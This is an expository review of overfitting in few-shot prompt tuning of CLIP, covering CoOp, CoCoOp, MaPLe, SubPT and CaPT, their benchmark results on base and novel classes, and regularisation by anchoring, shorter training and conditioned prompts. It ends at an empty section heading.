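# Overfitting in few-shot prompt tuning of CLIP, and regularisation by anchoring, dropout and random prompts

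## CLIP, learned prompts and the tests of generalisation

Prompt tuning adapts a large pretrained model to a new task by training a few vectors in the model's input while its weights stay frozen. In image recognition the usual model is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. A user can classify photographs of dogs with CLIP by writing a short phrase for each breed, such as "a photo of a beagle", and choosing the breed whose phrase matches the photograph best. Prompt tuning keeps the word "beagle" and replaces the words before it with vectors learned by gradient descent from labelled photographs, usually sixteen or fewer per class.

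The learned vectors tend to raise accuracy on the base classes, whose images were used in training. On novel classes, which belong to the same dataset but were not used in training, they often reduce accuracy below what CLIP achieves with the handwritten phrase. The many remedies researchers have tried for this overfitting include penalties that keep the learned prompt close to the frozen model (anchors), random deletion of units during training (dropout), and probability distributions over prompts in place of a single prompt. Nearly all of them modify one basic method, CoOp, which depends on how CLIP classifies images.

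### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained them together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). The image encoder is either a ResNet (a convolutional network) or a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Most prompt-tuning experiments use a vision transformer called ViT-B/16. The text encoder is also a transformer. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector of 512 numbers, and passes the sequence through twelve layers. The output at the end-of-text marker represents the whole text. A linear projection after each encoder then maps the image and the text to vectors of the same length in a shared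 space.

Training determines where those points lie, and it uses no fixed list of classes. For a batch of N image-text pairs, CLIP computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text, which gives an N × N table. The loss pushes up the N diagonal entries, which belong to true pairs, and pushes down the N² − N others. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs.

A classifier falls out of this almost for free. Write f for the feature vector of an image x, and wₖ for the feature vector of the text that describes class k. With K classes, the probability of class k is

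p(k | x) = exp(cos(f, wₖ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f, wⱼ) / τ),

where the sum runs over all K classes. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. The exponentials and the division, together known as the softmax, turn K similarities into K probabilities that add up to one. The temperature τ controls how sharply the softmax separates the classes.

The temperature τ matters because cosine similarities in CLIP fall within a narrow range. Suppose an image has similarity 0.27 with "a photo of a dog", 0.25 with "a photo of a cat" and 0.22 with "a photo of a car" (invented numbers). With τ = 1, the three probabilities are each about a third. With τ = 0.01, they are about 88, 12 and 0.6 per cent. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07, learned it during training, and capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100 to keep training stable. At that cap, a difference of 0.01 in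 cosine similarity multiplies the odds between two classes by e (about 2.7), so small movements of the text vectors can change a prediction.

The formula also describes a linear classifier on normalised features, with the vectors wₖ as its weights. A conventional classifier learns one weight vector per class from labelled images, whereas CLIP's text encoder generates each vector from a description of the class. Adding a class therefore requires only a new description.

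The wording of that text affects accuracy. Radford and colleagues found that "A photo of a {label}." beat the bare class name by 1.3 points on ImageNet, a dataset of 1,000 object classes. Part of the reason is that a class name alone can be ambiguous. "Boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete, so adding "a type of pet" helps on a pet dataset. Finding such phrases is slow, and the results can be sensitive to small changes in wording. The CoOp paper reports a case in which adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than five points.

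### CoOp: vectors in place of words

That sensitivity was the motive for Context Optimization, or CoOp, which Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, introduced. The text encoder never receives words as such, only the 512-number vectors that stand for tokens. Nothing forces those vectors to correspond to real words, so CoOp lets training choose them. The prompt for class k becomes

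tₖ = (v₁, v₂, …, v_M, cₖ),

where v₁ to v_M are learned vectors and cₖ is the ordinary word embedding of the class name (several vectors, if the name has several tokens). The text encoder g maps this sequence to a class vector wₖ = g(tₖ), which goes into the same softmax formula as before.

Training takes n labelled images and minimises the cross-entropy

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where yᵢ is the correct class of image xᵢ. The loss is small when the correct class has a probability near one. Its gradient runs back through the softmax and the whole text encoder to the vectors v₁ to v_M, and only these change. Both encoders stay frozen, which also means that CoOp leaves the features of every image exactly where CLIP put them. All it can do is move the class vectors. It cannot move them one by one, either, since the same M vectors stand in front of every class name.

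With 16 vectors of width 512, CoOp trains 16 × 512 = 8,192 parameters, compared with about 150 million in the whole of CLIP with ViT-B/16. Tonoy, Ghiasvand and colleagues (2026) still treat this configuration as standard in *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases*. Some experiments use only four vectors, or 2,048 parameters, and start them from the embeddings of "a photo of a" instead of from random numbers. "CoOp" can mean either version, which matters when comparing papers.

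The learned vectors are hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues looked up the vocabulary entry nearest to each one but drew no firm conclusion from the results. A few of the words fitted the task, such as "fluffy" and "paw" for pets, but the words made no sense when read in order.

A learned prompt can be used with classes outside the training set because the class name keeps its own place in the sequence. To add a class, one puts the new name after v₁ to v_M and runs the text encoder once, without retraining. But the resulting class vector may not be a good one. Unlike a handwritten phrase, the learned vectors were fitted to the base classes alone, and the training loss favoured any setting that told those classes apart, whatever its effect on other names.

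### Kinds of learned prompt

The version of CoOp described so far uses a shared prompt, which is one set of vectors for all classes. In 2021 Zhou and colleagues also tried class-specific prompts, in which each class has its own M vectors. The parameter count then grows with the number of classes, reaching 819,200 for 100 classes with 16 vectors each. Class-specific prompts did better on some datasets with fine distinctions, such as car models and flower species, and on textures and satellite images, particularly at 16 images per class. With fewer than eight images per class, they mostly did worse than a shared prompt. They also lose the ability to handle new classes, which is what makes CLIP attractive, because a new class has no learned vectors of its own and no obvious set to borrow. Work on novel classes therefore almost always uses shared prompts.

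A shared prompt can still vary from image to image. The same four authors proposed this six months later as CoCoOp, in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022). CoCoOp uses a small network to turn the image's features into one vector, which it adds to each of the learned vectors. This is slower, because every image needs its own pass of all the class prompts through the text encoder.

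Learned vectors can also go into the image encoder. A vision transformer takes a sequence of tokens, one per image patch, and extra vectors can join that sequence as they would a sentence. *Visual Prompt Tuning* (2022) distinguishes a shallow version, which adds learned vectors only at the first layer, from a deep version, which adds new ones at the input of every layer. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the field into prompts for the text input, prompts for the image input, and prompts that act on intermediate features inside the encoders.

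*MaPLe* (Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) combines all of these. It places two learned vectors in each of the first nine layers of the text encoder. At each of these layers, new learned vectors replace the previous layer's outputs at the prompt positions. MaPLe also adds prompts to the image encoder, using a linear layer to compute each one (width 768) from the corresponding text prompt (width 512) rather than learning it separately. Without the image prompts, and with text prompts only at the first layer, the method reduces to CoOp.

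Khattak and colleagues compared the placements under one protocol, averaged over eleven datasets:

| Where the learned vectors go | Base accuracy (%) | Novel accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both encoders, first layer only | 80.10 | 73.52 |
| Image encoder, several layers | 80.24 | 73.43 |
| Text encoder, several layers | 81.72 | 73.81 |
| Both encoders, several layers, learned separately | 82.15 | 74.07 |
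| Both encoders, several layers, image prompts computed from text prompts | 82.28 | 75.14 |

The differences on novel classes are modest, and the largest single gain comes from tying the two sets of prompts together, not from adding more prompts. However, the methods differ greatly in size. Each of the nine linear layers in MaPLe has 512 × 768 weights, so the connections alone hold about 3.5 million trainable values, several hundred times as many as CoOp's prompt. Unlike CoOp's prompt, an image prompt also changes the features of every picture, including pictures of novel classes, so a badly fitted one can do harm on both base and novel classes.

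### Four tests

Papers in this area have used nearly the same four tests since 2022. *Guided Prompt Evolution for Vision-Language Models Adaptation* (2026) uses all four, and *MMLoP* (2026), a method with prompts in both encoders, reports results on three.

The tests use eleven image datasets. ImageNet (1,000 classes) and Caltech101 (100 in this benchmark) cover general objects. Five require fine distinctions within one kind of thing: OxfordPets (37), StanfordCars (196), Flowers102 (102), Food101 (101) and FGVCAircraft (100). The remaining four are SUN397 (397) for scenes, UCF101 (101) for human actions, DTD (47) for textures and EuroSAT (10) for satellite images.

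**Few-shot accuracy** is measured on the same classes used in training, so it does not show how well a prompt works on other classes. The number of shots is the number of labelled training images per class, normally 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, and accuracy is measured on the full test set. CoOp became known for its results on this test. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, it needed only two shots to clearly outperform zero-shot CLIP on average. Zero-shot CLIP uses a handwritten prompt and no training on the task. At 16 shots, CoOp's average lead was around 15 points. The lead exceeded 45 points on satellite images and 20 on textures, but was small on pets and food.

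The 2022 paper addressed that gap with a test of **base-to-novel generalisation**. Zhou and colleagues split the classes of each dataset into two equal halves, base and novel, and trained on 16 images from each base class. For the satellite dataset, this gives five base classes and 80 training images. They tested the two halves separately, so the classifier chose only among base names for base images and only among novel names for novel images. They also ran a harder variant in which the classifier chose among all the names, still with training on the base half only. In that variant, zero-shot CLIP reached 65.22 per cent, CoOp 65.55 and CoCoOp 69.13, so CoOp's training added only 0.33 percentage points to zero-shot CLIP's result.

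**Cross-dataset transfer** tests a prompt on datasets it was not trained on. The prompt is learned from 16 images of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then used on the other ten datasets with only the class names changed. *Generalizable Prompt Learning of CLIP* (Cui, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists average accuracies over the ten of 65.12% for zero-shot CLIP, 63.88% for CoOp and 65.74% for CoCoOp. On ImageNet itself, CoOp raised accuracy from 66.7% to 71.5%. It seems that a prompt can suit a thousand varied classes and still do slightly worse than a plain phrase on aircraft or textures.

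The **domain generalisation** test applies a prompt trained on ImageNet to four variants of the dataset, which use ImageNet classes but different images. ImageNetV2 is a new test set collected by the original procedure, and ImageNet-Sketch consists of sketches. ImageNet-A contains real photographs selected because standard classifiers fail on them, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each cover 200 of the classes.

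On this test CoOp does not look overfitted. Cui and colleagues report an average over the four variants of 59.28 for CoOp and 57.18 for zero-shot CLIP. But in the 2021 experiments with ResNet-50, a prompt of 16 vectors fell slightly below zero-shot CLIP on sketches (32.74 against 33.32) and renditions (54.96 against 56.00), while a prompt of four vectors stayed above it on both. A change of classes evidently hurts CoOp more than a change in image style.

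### A large gain and a large loss

The base-to-novel test yields two numbers per method, and papers usually rank methods by their harmonic mean (HM):

HM = 2 × base × novel / (base + novel).

In the 2022 comparison, with ViT-B/16 and a CoOp prompt of four vectors, zero-shot CLIP averaged 69.34 per cent on base classes and 74.22 on novel classes across the eleven datasets. CoOp averaged 82.69 and 63.22. So

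- zero-shot CLIP: 2 × 69.34 × 74.22 / 143.56 = 71.70
- CoOp: 2 × 82.69 × 63.22 / 145.91 = 71.66

Training CoOp on sixteen labelled images per class raised accuracy over CLIP by 13.35 points on the base classes and lowered it by 11.00 on the novel ones. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies barely changed, from 71.70 to 71.66, while the ordinary average rose from 71.78 to 72.96. The harmonic mean equals the ordinary average minus a penalty for imbalance, which is the square of half the gap between the two accuracies, divided by their average. The penalty is 1.30 for CoOp, which has a gap of 19.47 points, and 0.08 for CLIP, which has a gap of 4.88.

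Zero-shot CLIP scores higher on novel classes than on base classes, so the novel classes must be easier for it. A fair measure of the damage therefore compares CoOp's accuracy on novel classes with CLIP's on the same classes, rather than with CoOp's own base accuracy. That comparison favours CLIP in one respect because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the people who wrote its prompts had tuned them with all the classes of each dataset in view.

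CoOp was less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on the novel classes of all eleven datasets, by margins from 0.26 points on ImageNet to 21.45 on human actions. Its base accuracy was higher on every dataset except food. The near-tie in HM slightly favours CoOp because it comes from averaging the accuracies across datasets before computing the HM. Computing the HM for each dataset and then averaging gives 70.83 for CoOp and 71.59 for zero-shot CLIP.

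Cui and colleagues list milder figures for CoOp, with 82.63 on base classes and 67.99 on novel ones, for an HM of 74.60, which would make CoOp a clear improvement on CLIP. A recent replication is closer to the older, 2022 results. Tonoy and colleagues reran CoOp in 2026 on seven of the eleven datasets, with 16 vectors and 16 shots, and obtained 83.57 on base classes and 63.32 on novel ones. On the same seven datasets, the 2022 results average 83.17 and 63.79, and zero-shot CLIP averages 76.28 on novel classes. The two versions of CoOp differ in prompt length and starting point, so their agreement to within half a point is good evidence that the loss on novel classes is not an accident of one set of runs. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overfitting in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) also saw novel accuracy keep falling as training went on.

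Prompt tuning does not have to trade accuracy on novel classes for accuracy on base classes. In 2022, CoCoOp recovered most of the novel-class accuracy that CoOp had lost, scoring 80.47 on base classes and 71.69 on novel ones (HM 75.83), though it remained below zero-shot CLIP on novel classes. MaPLe passed CLIP's novel average later that year, by about one point. In the table that Cui and colleagues compiled, CoPrompt (2024) reaches 84.00 on base classes, above CoOp, and 77.23 on novel classes, about three points above zero-shot CLIP. *ProCAP* (Abbas, Daneshfar and Abdar, September 2026) reported a consistent improvement over MaPLe-style prompting. ProCAP learns prompts for both encoders, lets them exchange information through additional attention layers, and samples the prompts from a learned distribution during training, so we cannot tell from its accuracy alone how much of the improvement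 comes from regularisation and how much from the additional trainable components.

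## How tuned prompts overfit during training

The base-to-novel comparison measures accuracy only after training, so it doesn't show when the prompts begin to overfit. Ma and colleagues measured test accuracy after every epoch (one pass through the training images). On Caltech101, CoOp's accuracy on base classes rose for about ten epochs and then fell until training ended at epoch 50. Its accuracy on novel classes fell throughout training and ended far below that of zero-shot CLIP.

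Accuracy on base classes falls because the prompt overfits to the particular training images, so its predictions for other images of the same classes get worse. In earlier work that Ma and colleagues cite, this lowered accuracy by up to four percentage points by the end of training. Accuracy on novel classes falls for a different reason: the training loss does not include the names of those classes. *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which the loss pulls the prompt towards the base classes, whereas novel classes do better when the prompt stays near CLIP's original features.

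Either decline can occur without the other. Ma and colleagues found no overfitting on the base classes of Flowers102 and EuroSAT, but in their four-shot experiments CoOp scored lower than zero-shot CLIP on the novel classes of both datasets, with 35.67 per cent against 66.18 on EuroSAT and 63.55 against 73.97 on Flowers102. More images per base class do not solve this problem, since CoOp lost 11 points with sixteen shots in the 2022 comparison.

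### Why training gives no warning

The loss on the training images keeps falling through both declines, and training accuracy keeps rising. Because of the softmax, the loss can keep falling after it has stopped being informative. Suppose the correct class leads its only rival by 0.02 in cosine similarity. With τ = 0.01, its probability is 88 per cent and the loss is 0.127. If training widens the lead to 0.05, the probability rises to 99.3 per cent and the loss drops to 0.007. The prediction was already correct, but the gradient has changed the prompt and therefore the class vector of every other name.

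CoOp is also overconfident on novel classes, so its high probabilities there are often misleading. *M-PFT* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 12.63 for CoOp on these classes, compared with 4.43 for zero-shot CLIP. This measure groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

The standard safeguard against overfitting is to track accuracy on a validation set, labelled images kept out of training, and stop when it begins to fall. With only one labelled image per class, none can be set aside. With a few more, one could set aside an image per class, but 50 base classes would give only 50 validation images, and an accuracy near 90 per cent would then have a standard error of about four points. Comparing two checkpoints on the same images is less noisy than this suggests, but the accuracy still moves in steps of two points,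 and the decline to be detected is no more than about four. Such a set would also contain only base classes, so detecting the decline on novel classes would require keeping whole classes out of training.

Many published methods have avoided the difficulty by using more labels than the number of shots implies. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that recent adapters, small modules trained on top of CLIP's features, relied on a large test subset to set important hyperparameters for each dataset. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* that the protocol the field inherited from CoOp still includes validation images beyond the nominal shots.

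It is less clear whether one can choose well using the shots alone. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) used cross-validation and a related criterion to choose the stopping checkpoint and one other setting on language tasks with 32 training examples. The choices did about as well as random ones or worse, and several points worse than the best. The 2026 work on blending ratios is more encouraging. It classifies images with a weighted mix of CLIP's text vector for a class and the average of that class's training images. Choosing the weight by leaving out one training image at a time came within 0.9 points of choosing it on the test set. But the weight is a single number that one can evaluate on stored features, while choosing a prompt's stopping epoch this way would require training a new prompt for every image left out.

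### Early and late directions

Ma and colleagues studied how the prompt changes when accuracy on base classes starts to fall. They used CoOp with a ResNet-50 image encoder and 16 randomly initialised prompt vectors. These vectors contain 8,192 numbers in total, so the prompt is a point in 8,192-dimensional space that moves along a path during training.

In theory, the path follows the gradient flow, which is what gradient descent becomes when its steps are infinitely small:

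dv/dt = −∇L(v),

where v is the whole prompt and L the loss. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of two factors, one for how the text features respond to the prompt and one for how the loss responds to the text features. Ma and colleagues treat the factor for the loss as constant, because the class names and training images stay fixed. This can only be an approximation, since that factor contains the predicted probabilities, and these change as the prompt does. Their measurements do not depend on the approximation, however, because they come from saved prompts and not from the gradient itself.

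They saved the prompt at the end of each of 50 epochs and applied principal component analysis separately to the prompts from epochs 1 to 10 and from epochs 31 to 50. This method finds the direction along which the saved prompts vary most around their average, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. On Caltech101, the first direction accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance in both periods, so the prompt moved in nearly a straight line during each.

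The two lines hardly overlapped. The inner product of two directions of unit length is 1 or −1 if they lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. Between the leading early and late directions it was −0.0099 on Caltech101, −0.0124 on OxfordPets, −0.0547 on StanfordCars and −0.0559 on DTD. (The minus signs have no meaning, because the analysis can return either end of a line.)

These values are small, but two random directions in 8,192 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/√8192, or 0.011, in magnitude. The results for Caltech101 and OxfordPets are therefore what one would expect of two unrelated directions. They show that the prompt changed direction between early and late training, which could happen with or without overfitting. It would be useful to make the same measurement on Flowers102 and EuroSAT, where base accuracy did not fall, but the published table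 does not include them. If the early and late directions were just as unrelated there, the change in direction could not by itself explain the decline in base accuracy.

### What the reruns establish

To test whether the late directions do the harm, Ma and colleagues trained CoOp twice more from the same starting point on Caltech101, with one shot. In each rerun, they restricted the prompt to the directions found in one of the two stretches. The update became

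v ← v − α UᵀU ∇L(v),

where α is the learning rate and the rows of U are the retained directions. Multiplying by UᵀU projects the gradient onto the subspace that those directions span and discards the rest of it.

With the early directions, test accuracy on base classes rose to its best level and stayed there. With the late directions, it rose and then fell, much as in the original run. Ma and colleagues conclude that CoOp learns generalisable features early in training and spurious ones later. A spurious feature usually means a pattern that goes with the right label in the training images but not in general, such as a background that happens to recur.

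The reruns are better evidence than the inner products because they show the effect of changing the training. They also show that confining the prompt to a small subspace is not enough to prevent the decline, since both reruns confined it this way and only one prevented the decline.

But accuracy also rose at first in the rerun with the late directions, which should not have happened if those directions carried only spurious features. Ma and colleagues reply that principal component analysis does not use the order of the saved prompts, so it recovers the line along which the prompt moved but not which way it moved. This explanation is fair, but it weakens the conclusion. It implies that the same directions can help or harm, depending on where the prompt goes along them, which is hard to reconcile with a division into good early features and bad late ones.

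The successful rerun may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the projection acts as a kind of early stopping. Its subspace came from prompts saved before accuracy began to fall, so it tends to keep the new run near the region where the original run did best. A rerun confined to random directions and an ordinary run stopped at epoch 10 would help test this explanation. The experiment also did not identify any visual pattern that the late prompt relied on, so "spurious" here describes only the effect on test accuracy. The published curves for the two reruns cover one dataset at one shot.

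### SubPT and NFL

The successful rerun is also the proposed remedy, Subspace Prompt Tuning or SubPT. It works as follows:

1. Train CoOp as usual and save the prompt after every epoch.
2. Take the prompts saved up to a chosen epoch and compute their leading directions by principal component analysis.
3. Return to the original starting point and train again, projecting every gradient onto those directions.

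Ma and colleagues used the first 10 epochs and five directions for one shot, rising to the first 50 epochs and ten directions for sixteen shots. Accuracy stayed within half a point on both Caltech101 and Food101 when the number of directions varied between 5 and 30. The projection adds about 0.01 seconds to a training step of 0.19 seconds, but the method also needs the preliminary run, which roughly doubles the training time.

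The choice of epochs matters more. On Food101 with one shot, CoOp scored 74.52, while SubPT scored 77.18 with directions from the first 10 epochs and 74.45 with directions from all 50. This is consistent with the late epochs bringing in harmful directions. On Caltech101 with one shot, however, the corresponding scores were 87.37, 88.72 and 88.19, so more than half the gain remained when the late epochs were included. About half remained on Food101 with four shots. In the other three cases that Ma and colleagues tested, the gain disappeared. It seems that confining the prompt to a few directions can help somewhat whichever epochs they come from, and that directions from early training usually help more.

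In the same experiments, CoOp scored 74.52 on Food101 with one shot, 72.48 with two and 73.54 with four. Accuracy was lower with two and four shots most likely because those runs lasted 100 epochs instead of 50.

SubPT does not mention novel classes. For these, Ma and colleagues added a second loss, the Novel Feature Learner or NFL. It takes n class names outside the training set and encodes each name twice, once with the learned prompt (giving wᵢ) and once with the frozen model and an average of 80 handwritten templates (giving wᵢ*). The loss is

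L_NFL = (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − wᵢᵀwᵢ*),

which is zero when each pair of vectors points the same way. Training minimises the cross-entropy plus λ times this term, with λ = 1. NFL is thus an anchor, and it needs names but no images. In few-shot classification, the names were 100 ImageNet classes chosen at random. In the base-to-novel test, they were the novel classes themselves, an advantage that CoOp and CoCoOp did not have.

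Averaged over the eleven datasets, with ResNet-50 and four shots, Ma and colleagues obtained:

| Method | Base accuracy (%) | Novel accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 65.17 | 69.05 |
| CoOp | 72.10 | 58.75 |
| CoCoOp | 71.91 | 60.42 |
| CoOp with SubPT | 72.57 | 62.30 |
| CoOp with SubPT and NFL | 72.96 | 66.91 |

SubPT came out of an analysis of base classes, but at four shots it improved CoOp's accuracy on those classes by only 0.47 points. It improved accuracy on novel classes by 3.55 points, about a third of what CoOp had lost relative to zero-shot CLIP. Adding NFL raised novel-class accuracy by another 4.61 points, to 2.14 points below CLIP's.

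On some datasets, SubPT raised novel accuracy but lowered base accuracy, which the averages don't show. On FGVCAircraft, novel accuracy rose from 16.92 to 21.78, while base accuracy fell from 22.63 to 19.09, losing most of CoOp's gain over zero-shot CLIP (18.79). On EuroSAT, novel accuracy rose by about five points and base accuracy fell by about three. Ma and colleagues had seen no overfitting on EuroSAT or Flowers102, so they computed the directions for both from the whole training run. The gain on EuroSAT's novel classes therefore did not come from separating early training from late training. Using the whole run also brings back the validation problem, because someone with only the few labelled images could not have known that the two datasets needed different treatment.

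NFL can reduce accuracy because it also transfers CLIP's mistakes. Adding it to SubPT lowered base accuracy from 66.28 to 63.73 on textures and from 74.10 to 72.71 on human actions.

SubPT looks better when the prompt is used on other datasets or image styles. After training on ImageNet, CoOp averaged 53.07 accuracy on the ten other datasets, and CoOp with SubPT averaged 57.68. Adding NFL raised that by only about half a point. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, SubPT raised accuracy from 53.51 to 57.58, above zero-shot CLIP's 56.00. In object detection, a prompt learned from one example per class lowered the detection score on novel categories from 7.4 to 6.4, and SubPT raised it to 9.7.

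### Ending prompt training sooner

If accuracy on novel classes falls throughout training, shorter training should lower it less. Two sets of results from 2025 support this, although neither comes from an experiment designed to isolate the effect of training length.

*Rethinking Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Two Stages* (Farina, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) tracked accuracy during training for three methods that change a small part of CLIP's weights instead of its prompt. LoRA adds small trainable matrices to CLIP's existing weight matrices, BitFit trains only the bias terms, and LayerNorm tuning trains the scale and shift of the normalisation layers. With sixteen shots on texture and aircraft datasets, accuracy on both base and novel classes rose at first. After a breakpoint, novel-class accuracy fell while base-class accuracy kept rising. LayerNorm tuning reached the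 breakpoint far later than the other two methods. The pattern also appeared on other datasets, with slight exceptions for OxfordPets and Food101.

Farina and colleagues describe the later stage as specialisation in the available classes rather than overfitting, because base accuracy on held-out images is still improving. The main difference from Ma and colleagues' results with CoOp is that accuracy on novel classes rises at first. One likely reason is that the weight-based methods also change the image features, while CoOp can only move the class vectors. Changing the image features can adapt CLIP to textures or aircraft in general, which helps every class in the dataset. The starting points also differ, since the weight-based methods begin with CLIP intact and Ma and colleagues began with random vectors. Measuring accuracy once per epoch would also miss a very short rise within the first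 epoch.

Farina and colleagues built a two-stage method around the breakpoint. They adapt the model for part of the training budget, then freeze it and spend the remaining steps training the class vectors of the base classes directly, as an ordinary linear classifier. At test time, base classes use these trained vectors, while novel classes go through the text encoder as the first stage left it, so the second stage cannot affect them.

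The supplement to *Rethinking Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Two Stages* applies the paper's two-stage method to CoOp, spending 30 per cent of the training budget on the prompt. Averaged over eleven datasets, accuracy on novel classes was 68.27 per cent, compared with 63.22 for CoOp in the 2022 results, and accuracy on base classes was 83.49, compared with 82.69. The gain on novel classes has to come from training the prompt for less time, because the second stage does not affect them. The comparison is imperfect, since the CoOp figures come from the earlier publication and the new ImageNet run was shorter overall. On EuroSAT, novel accuracy fell from 54.74 to 50.76. Farina and colleagues had chosen the 30 per cent share for LoRA, using ImageNet's validation set, and kept it for CoOp rather than tuning it on each dataset.

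In *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) retrained CoOp for only ten epochs and obtained an accuracy of 80.82% on base classes and 69.68% on novel ones. Within those ten epochs, the harmonic mean of the two fell overall as base accuracy rose, so novel accuracy must have been falling from early on. A short schedule appears to recover five or six of the eleven points that CoOp lost on novel classes. Differences in schedule length probably also explain some of the disagreement between papers about how badly CoOp does.

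More recent work has tried to avoid the compromise by training more than one prompt. *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, from November 2026, starts with a prompt trained on base classes and derives two others, one for specialisation and one for generalisation. At test time it mixes their text features in a fixed proportion, so classification takes no more computation than with a single prompt. During training, an extra loss term keeps the classification loss low for every mixture of the two, and an anchor preserves CLIP's original predictions. The average harmonic mean over eleven datasets was higher than with MERGETUNE, an earlier merging method, whether the starting prompt came from CoOp or from KgCoOp, a variant of CoOp with an anchor.

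### Prompts that depend on the image

Zhou and colleagues argued in 2022 that CoOp overfits because its prompt is fixed and ends up suited only to the classes used in training. Their early remedy, CoCoOp, instead varies the prompt with each image. They expected such a prompt to describe the image, much as a caption does, and therefore to carry over to new classes.

The small network that CoCoOp adds to CoOp is called Meta-Net. If π(x) is its output for an image x, each learned vector becomes

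vₘ(x) = vₘ + π(x).

Meta-Net compresses the 512 image features to 32 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, and expands the result back to 512. This adds 32,768 weights to the 2,048 of a four-vector prompt, and training adjusts both sets together.

CoCoOp's gain over CoOp on novel classes averaged 8.47 points but varied across datasets. It exceeded ten points on five of the eleven datasets, including 17.40 on human actions and 14.82 on textures, but was only 1.41 on aircraft. CoCoOp beat zero-shot CLIP on the novel classes of ImageNet, OxfordPets, Food101 and SUN397 but fell short on the other seven datasets, by 12.58 points on aircraft. Its largest drop from CoOp on base classes was 7.63 points, on StanfordCars.

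Zhou and colleagues tested whether extra parameters alone could explain CoCoOp's improvement over CoOp. They trained CoOp on ImageNet with 60 vectors, or 30,720 parameters. Its accuracy on novel classes fell to 65.34%, from 67.88% with four vectors, while CoCoOp reached 70.43%. Lengthening the prompt therefore does not reproduce Meta-Net's benefit. The experiment does not show whether Meta-Net helps because it receives the image or for some other reason.

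Later experiments raised doubts about CoCoOp. In the ResNet-50 comparison by Ma and colleagues, it gained only 1.67 points over CoOp on novel classes, and its base accuracy on Caltech101 still fell late in training. That comparison used four shots and 16 random vectors, whereas Zhou and colleagues had used sixteen shots and four vectors initialised from "a photo of a". CoOp also had the higher average with three of four image encoders on DOSCO-2k, a benchmark in which the classes stay the same and the surroundings change. In those runs, Zhou and colleagues used a validation set of 400 images per dataset to pick the best checkpoint for both methods.

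Training length also affects the comparison between CoOp and CoCoOp. CoCoOp's published results come from ten epochs of training. When Zhang and colleagues trained CoOp for ten epochs too, its novel accuracy was 69.68, only 2.01 points below CoCoOp's 71.69. The two figures come from different implementations, but they suggest that much of CoCoOp's original lead came from its training schedule rather than from conditioning the prompt on the image.

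Zhang and colleagues then tested the role of the image by changing Meta-Net's input. In one variant, they replaced the features of every image with a single vector of random noise, in both training and testing. This version beat CoCoOp on both base and novel classes, which suggests that the image features did not help CoCoOp. Because the noise is fixed, Meta-Net's output is the same for every image, and the finished prompt is a shared prompt like the one CoOp learns. Any advantage it has must come from how the extra network changes training.

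Zhang and colleagues also tried other inputs to Meta-Net, first the average image features of the whole task and then the average for each class. Both beat CoCoOp, and the class averages worked better. Neither is usable in practice, because both require labelled images of the novel classes. Class names, however, are always available. With CLIP's text features for each name as input, accuracy came close to that of the class averages. Unlike CoOp's class-specific prompts, these prompts also work for new classes, because Meta-Net computes the adjustment from the name.

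Their method based on this finding, CaPT, also changes the loss so that training pushes base classes with similar names apart less strongly. Adding the name-conditioned prompt to the ten-epoch CoOp raised novel accuracy from 69.68 to 72.94, and changing the loss raised it to 73.92, just under zero-shot CLIP's 74.22. Base accuracy rose by half a point. CaPT added four seconds to a training run of 6,161 seconds, because its prompts vary by class and not by image. CoCoOp, whose prompts do vary by image, took about seven times as long per training step as CoOp in the timings by Ma and colleagues.

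The gain of 4.24 points is spread unevenly across datasets. Novel accuracy rose from 16.80 to 34.17 on aircraft and from 58.70 to 69.00 on EuroSAT. Those two datasets account for about 2.5 of the 4.24 points, while accuracy on ImageNet and OxfordPets barely changed. When added to four stronger or more recent methods, CaPT improved the average harmonic mean by between 0.78 and 3.89 points, though with one of them it lowered novel accuracy on textures by more than three points.

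The source of the class information also affected accuracy on novel classes, which was between 71.25% and 71.89% with three sets of word vectors unrelated to CLIP, compared with 73.92% with CLIP's own text encoder. Roughly half of CaPT's gain over CoOp therefore depends on giving the prompt the frozen CLIP model's own encoding of each class name.

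## Why a few thousand parameters can still overfit

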